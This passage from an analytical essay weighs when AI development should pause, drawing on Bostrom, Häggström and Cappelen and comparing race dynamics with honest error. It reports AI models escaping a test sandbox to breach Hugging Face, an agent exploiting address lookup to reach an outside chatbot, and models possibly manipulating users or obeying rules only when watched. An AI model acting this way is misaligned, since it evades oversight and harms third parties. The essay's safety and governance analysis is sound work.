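The constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year makes waiting look worse than it would be in the early years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, developers should keep waiting until the risk falls to about 7 percent. The true threshold is between 7 and 20 percent, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Both figures are far above the model's 1 percent limit.

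In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He emphasizes in a preface that he left out the perspective of minimizing existential risk, and that this and other factors would affect which timeline is best overall. The paper cites his 2003 work, which found that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk. He has therefore given reasons for both haste and delay, depending on whose interests count.

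Häggström finds the case for haste abhorrent in the present circumstances, and says the same of a recent paper by Amodei. In his earlier paper, Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving the passengers five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing them all. Bostrom could answer that in his version the passengers are dying and the hospital is on the other side of the bridge. But the patient in Bostrom's analogy is deciding about only one life, and can usually wait for a better surgeon if one is coming.

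Other people's limits fall in between. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". Häggström doesn't give a number but says his limit is well below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10 percent.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning would classify some cases differently. A coordinated group that would accept a risk of up to 20 percent, and correctly estimates the risk at 15 percent, would launch without any pressure from a rival. If catastrophe followed, it would be neither Type-2a, because the group coordinated, nor Type-0, because the group judged the risk correctly and knowingly accepted it.

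It is hard to know how many developers think this way. Häggström suggests four explanations for why the companies press on:

- They think somebody else will build the technology if they don't.
- Each believes that humanity will be better off if it gets there first.
- Their culture makes them confident that they can solve alignment in time.
- They respond to short-term commercial incentives.

An agreement with rivals would remove the first two motives. Overconfidence would remain, and could lead to a Type-0 disaster if the usual checks did not correct it. Commercial incentives would partly remain, since developers who stopped competing would still want to sell their products. Häggström thinks all four motives contribute, but the companies' statements about rivals are evidence only for the first two.

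### Whose agreement counts

Bostrom's test depends on what the "key actors" would do if they were adequately coordinated, which can depend on who they are. Suppose the leading developers form a pact, and a successful launch is worth 10 to them because they keep much of the profit. A catastrophe is still worth −99, since it would kill them too. They would then launch at any estimated risk below 10/109, or about 9 percent. At an estimated risk of 5 percent, they would launch, but a group representing everybody would refuse. If the true risk is 60 percent, the mixed case in the table becomes Type-0 when only the developers count as key actors, but stays mixed when the public counts too.

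Bostrom's definition leaves open which is right, but in his note on particle accelerators he treats the gap between science funders and taxpayers as a coordination problem. The gap between AI developers and the public is the same kind of problem, with much more at stake. By that standard, developers are not adequately coordinated if they agree among themselves to take a risk that the public would reject.

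Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth is in the same shares. Many Americans therefore have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, even if they fear the technology. But people without shares, including most of the world's population, would face the same catastrophe without the financial gain.

Häggström considers whether everyone at risk would have to consent. A patient can refuse medical treatment, but if each of eight billion people could refuse a technology, almost no large project would go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that if people couldn't refuse, it would be wrong to call this informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical standard does not carry over, and asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know the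 subject. He wrote in 2025 that no such elections had taken place. He also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the AI race.

The Future of Life Institute also tried to give the public a say. In October 2025 it published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The letter had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Although signatures are not a vote, requiring public buy-in would rule out a decision by the developers alone. Elected officials have also become involved. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind several state laws called recent incidents with AI agents a warning shot.

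Governments are key actors as well as representatives. An agreement among American companies would still leave the United States facing China, and each country would be in the position of the lone developer. Häggström doubts that Chinese leaders are any more eager than American ones to destroy the world. If both governments estimated that the risk was above the coordinated limit, both would prefer to wait, provided each could be sure the other would wait too.

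Even perfect coordination would not make people agree on how much risk to take. If safety research cuts the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth each year, a patient with a 5 percent chance of dying this year stops gaining from waiting once the AI risk falls to about 33 percent. A healthy 20-year-old, with about a 0.07 percent chance of dying this year, should wait until the AI risk is below 1 percent, unless life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Future people lose nothing from a delay as long as they are eventually born, but they cannot vote.

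## Which safeguards fit which diagnosis

Bostrom argues that greater caution can prevent a Type-0 disaster but does much less against other kinds of danger. If the actor whose decision matters most examines a technology more carefully, it may find the hidden flaw and hold back. This helps only if less careful actors don't soon get the same technology, or if something else has made the world safe by the time they do. In a Type-2a case, one actor's caution may not achieve much, because its rivals still have reasons to go ahead.

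Risk assessment lowers risk only if someone acts on the findings. Bostrom notes that it can also raise risk by producing dangerous information. For example, a detailed report on how an AI system could escape its controls might help a system that was trying to escape.

Bostrom also doubts that appeals for caution have much effect on people who gain profit or prestige from a risk that falls mostly on others. Restraining them may take stronger global governance. He is unimpressed by the excuse that somebody else would develop the technology anyway. If a scientist's work made no difference to when an invention arrived, it would be a waste of time and money. If it does make a difference, stopping would delay the invention, and even a month could matter.

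### Remedies for error and remedies for rivalry

Developers who are honestly mistaken need better information while they can still change course. Outside reviewers can provide it because they don't share all of the developer's assumptions. A reviewer of the Castle Bravo design, for example, might have asked what the lithium-7 would do. Research on how failures arise helps reviewers know which questions to ask, as the work on emergent misalignment has done for AI. Staged release gives a system to a few people first, so that early failures do less damage, but like review and research, it takes time.

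Developers can also limit the harm from flaws that nobody has found. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where and for what purpose people use an AI system, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. Developers can set these limits without knowing the system's goals. The limits also protect against ordinary malfunctions, which would probably happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. However, Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate its users into giving it more access.

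If developers already know that the risk is too high and are taking it because of a rival, more study would mostly confirm what they know. They need different incentives, or rules that also bind their rivals. A regulator could refuse to license dangerous systems, or governments could agree to stop developing them and let each other verify compliance. Bostrom adds that friendlier attitudes among a few powerful states could help a great deal with a Type-2a vulnerability. For example, the threat of a nuclear first strike would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do.

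In a mixed case, developers need both an agreement and more study. The agreement usually has to come first, because without it they have no time for that study.

### What a year of study is worth

A small example shows when delay pays. As before, a successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe −99 and no launch 0. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that its technology has a hidden fatal flaw. Launching now is worth

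0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−99) = 0.50.

The developer could instead study the technology for a year. The delay costs 5 percent of the benefit, and the study has an even chance of finding the flaw if there is one, in which case the developer cancels the launch. The chance of catastrophe falls to 0.25 percent, and the plan is worth

0.995 × 0.95 + 0.0025 × (−99) ≈ 0.70.

| What happens | Expected value to the developer |
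|---|---|
| The developer launches now | 0.50 |
| It studies for a year and cancels if it finds the flaw | 0.70 |
| It studies for a year and launches whatever it finds | 0.45 |
| A rival launches the same technology during the year | About 0 |

The third row illustrates Bostrom's remark about risk assessment. A study that never changes the decision is worse than no study, because it delays the benefits without reducing the risk. If the developer acts on the results, the study is worth doing even if it has only about a one in ten chance of finding the flaw.

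In the last row, the developer gains only 0.5 from its rival's success, so its expected value is 0.995 × 0.5 − 0.005 × 99, or about zero. The developer has given up half the benefit, and the world faces the same 0.5 percent risk as if it had never waited. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of being overtaken that year is below about 28 percent. Sharing what it learns could lower that chance, since a rival that hears about the flaw in time may stop too.

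In a real Type-0 case the flaw exists, and the 0.5 percent is only what the developer believes. A study with an even chance of finding the flaw then cuts the chance of devastation from near certainty to about one half. Three independent studies would cut it to one in eight. But three teams that rely on the same mistaken assumption may all miss the flaw, which is another reason to bring in outsiders.

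At higher estimated risks, developers need much more time. If they start at 15 percent, one clean result lowers their estimate only to about 8 percent. Getting below the 1 percent limit for a coordinated group would take five clean results in a row, if each study independently had a 50 percent chance of detecting any danger that existed. Hardly any company could wait five years while a competitor carried on, so an agreement would have to last at least that long.

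### What companies do now

In July 2026 OpenAI made an error that resembles a Type-0 mistake on a very small scale. During a cybersecurity evaluation, one of its research models escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on this model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

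OpenAI responded mostly with remedies for hidden error. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment. It also extended its monitoring, so that detectors now read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers, which a less careful competitor doesn't have to pay. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after the run had met the company's new safety and security requirements.

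In November the company set out its approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

- In research, OpenAI keeps models off the internet and monitors them, because it does not think alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm.
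- In internal deployment, employees use a model for real work. The model can now reach the internet and the company's own code, so OpenAI first tests how well aligned it is and how easily people can monitor it.
- In external deployment, customers get access. Outside testers examine the most capable models beforehand, and OpenAI keeps looking for misuse and misbehavior afterwards.

This form of staged release would reveal some hidden flaws before they could do much harm. Outsiders also examined the July incident. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published their own findings. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

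The new safeguards have had at least one real test. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the delay in September came after a person had begun checking, so a faster cutoff helps only if someone decides to use it. OpenAI's system also stops work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

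OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra led it to shelve the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports the company's explanation that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. That persistence would also have been a selling point. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, points out that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke. Anthropic acknowledged in its release notes that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model might fail. The release shows that other companies keep releasing models when one holds back, but it isn't an example of Bostrom's incautious follower, because Sonnet 5.5 is a different model and nobody has shown that it had the same faults.

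Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Under the code, a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules. That addresses the misbehavior seen in the 2026 incidents, where models caused harm in pursuit of narrow goals. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a written rule can't remove a hidden flaw by itself, since a misaligned model might follow the code only when it thought somebody was watching.

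None of these measures does much about rivalry. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject the internal safety group's advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The Rundown AI notes that the framework also permits adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI's restraint therefore depends partly on what other developers do, much like Anthropic's.

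OpenAI seems to recognize the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki wrote in September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. OpenAI has also promised to press for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By December, the company was proposing shared limits that every lab would have to meet before making its systems more capable, but the proposal left open where the first limit should be and how to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

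Governments have done a little more. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes how the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. That request applied to one company, while California's frontier AI law applies more widely. Stix and colleagues report that developers are expected under that law to identify, respond to and report incidents in which people lose control of a system. Reporting spreads information about errors, so it is most useful against hidden risks and does less to stop a company that understands the danger but is afraid of coming second.

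### How safety work can backfire

Even the right kind of safeguard can do harm. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) worry that alignment work may create a false sense of security. If a technique makes today's systems behave well, companies and governments may skip precautions they would otherwise have taken, even though the technique might fail on more capable systems. A known danger could then go unnoticed. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements about whether a technique should keep working as AI improves, and ways to change or withdraw a system after release.

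They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. With the earlier numbers, a developer who values success at 10 will launch at any risk below about 9 percent, while the public's limit is 1 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, the developer holds the system back, and the expected value to the public is 0. If alignment research then lowers the risk to 5 percent, the developer launches, and the public's expected value falls to −4. If the research had lowered the risk to 0.5 percent, the public would have gained 0.5.

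Better research solves this incentive problem only if it gets all the way across the valley. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block releases that carry more risk than society accepts, and strong security to keep reckless groups from stealing a model. They still think alignment research is extremely valuable and expect institutions can manage these side effects.

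Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, offer a more radical objection. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her exchanges a few broken bones for a likely death. They argue that AI safety may be like the chalk, and rely on four premises:

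1. A serious safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, we should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and consider several ways out.

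One response is to deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. The reply is that safety depends on fallible people and equipment and has to be nearly perfect, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. If safety only keeps pace with danger, a brief lapse will eventually cause a failure. This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't make failure certain. If the yearly risk starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of never having a failure is about 82 percent. If human fallibility keeps the risk from ever falling below 0.1 percent a year, a failure will come eventually, but the average wait at that level is a thousand years.

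Another way out is to look beyond the first failure, since people may learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, and that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. A third way out is to limit the damage when a failure happens. They doubt this would work against the worst disasters, because some damage is irreversible and protective measures may also postpone the failure. But they accept that some measures can both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped. Limits on what an AI system can access may work the same way.

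The third premise seems the weakest. It applies to a patch that stops a model's visible misbehavior and lets the company keep building, but not to a test that leads a company to cancel a release, or a treaty that stops AI from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. They also concede in a footnote that if there is a limit to how bad things can get, the argument applies only until AI is powerful enough that a failure might be fatal. After that point, postponing the failure is simply a gain.

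Their argument is still a useful warning about hidden risk. Developers learn from small failures that something is wrong. If a safeguard prevents those failures without fixing the underlying flaw, the first serious failure could be one that devastates civilization.

### The cost of the wrong diagnosis

If people mistake a race for an honest error, they will fund more tests and get more accurate warnings that nobody follows. In the pure race described earlier, more research would only confirm that the risk was too high, and one side would still launch. The tests may even do harm by making a reckless release look careful.

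The opposite mistake is to treat a danger caused by honest error as if it were caused by a race. Governments might spend years negotiating a pact, and its members might then launch together because they all trust the same flawed test. A joint project could also replace several independent teams with one, leaving fewer people to notice the flaw. Strong global governance also has dangers, which Bostrom acknowledges are very serious.

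People could also see a grave danger where there is none. A year of unnecessary study is a loss of 0.05 in the example, and the real harm would include patients who die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped to develop. An unnecessary treaty could last much longer than a year, and the institutions that enforce it might be hard to dismantle.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, an agreement to wait is most useful if it also requires its members to pay for independent tests and share the results. Waiting protects careful developers from being overtaken, and the tests could reveal a mistake they all share. The agreement could also set a review date, when it would end if the tests had found no flaw and outside reviewers thought the tests would have caught a real one.
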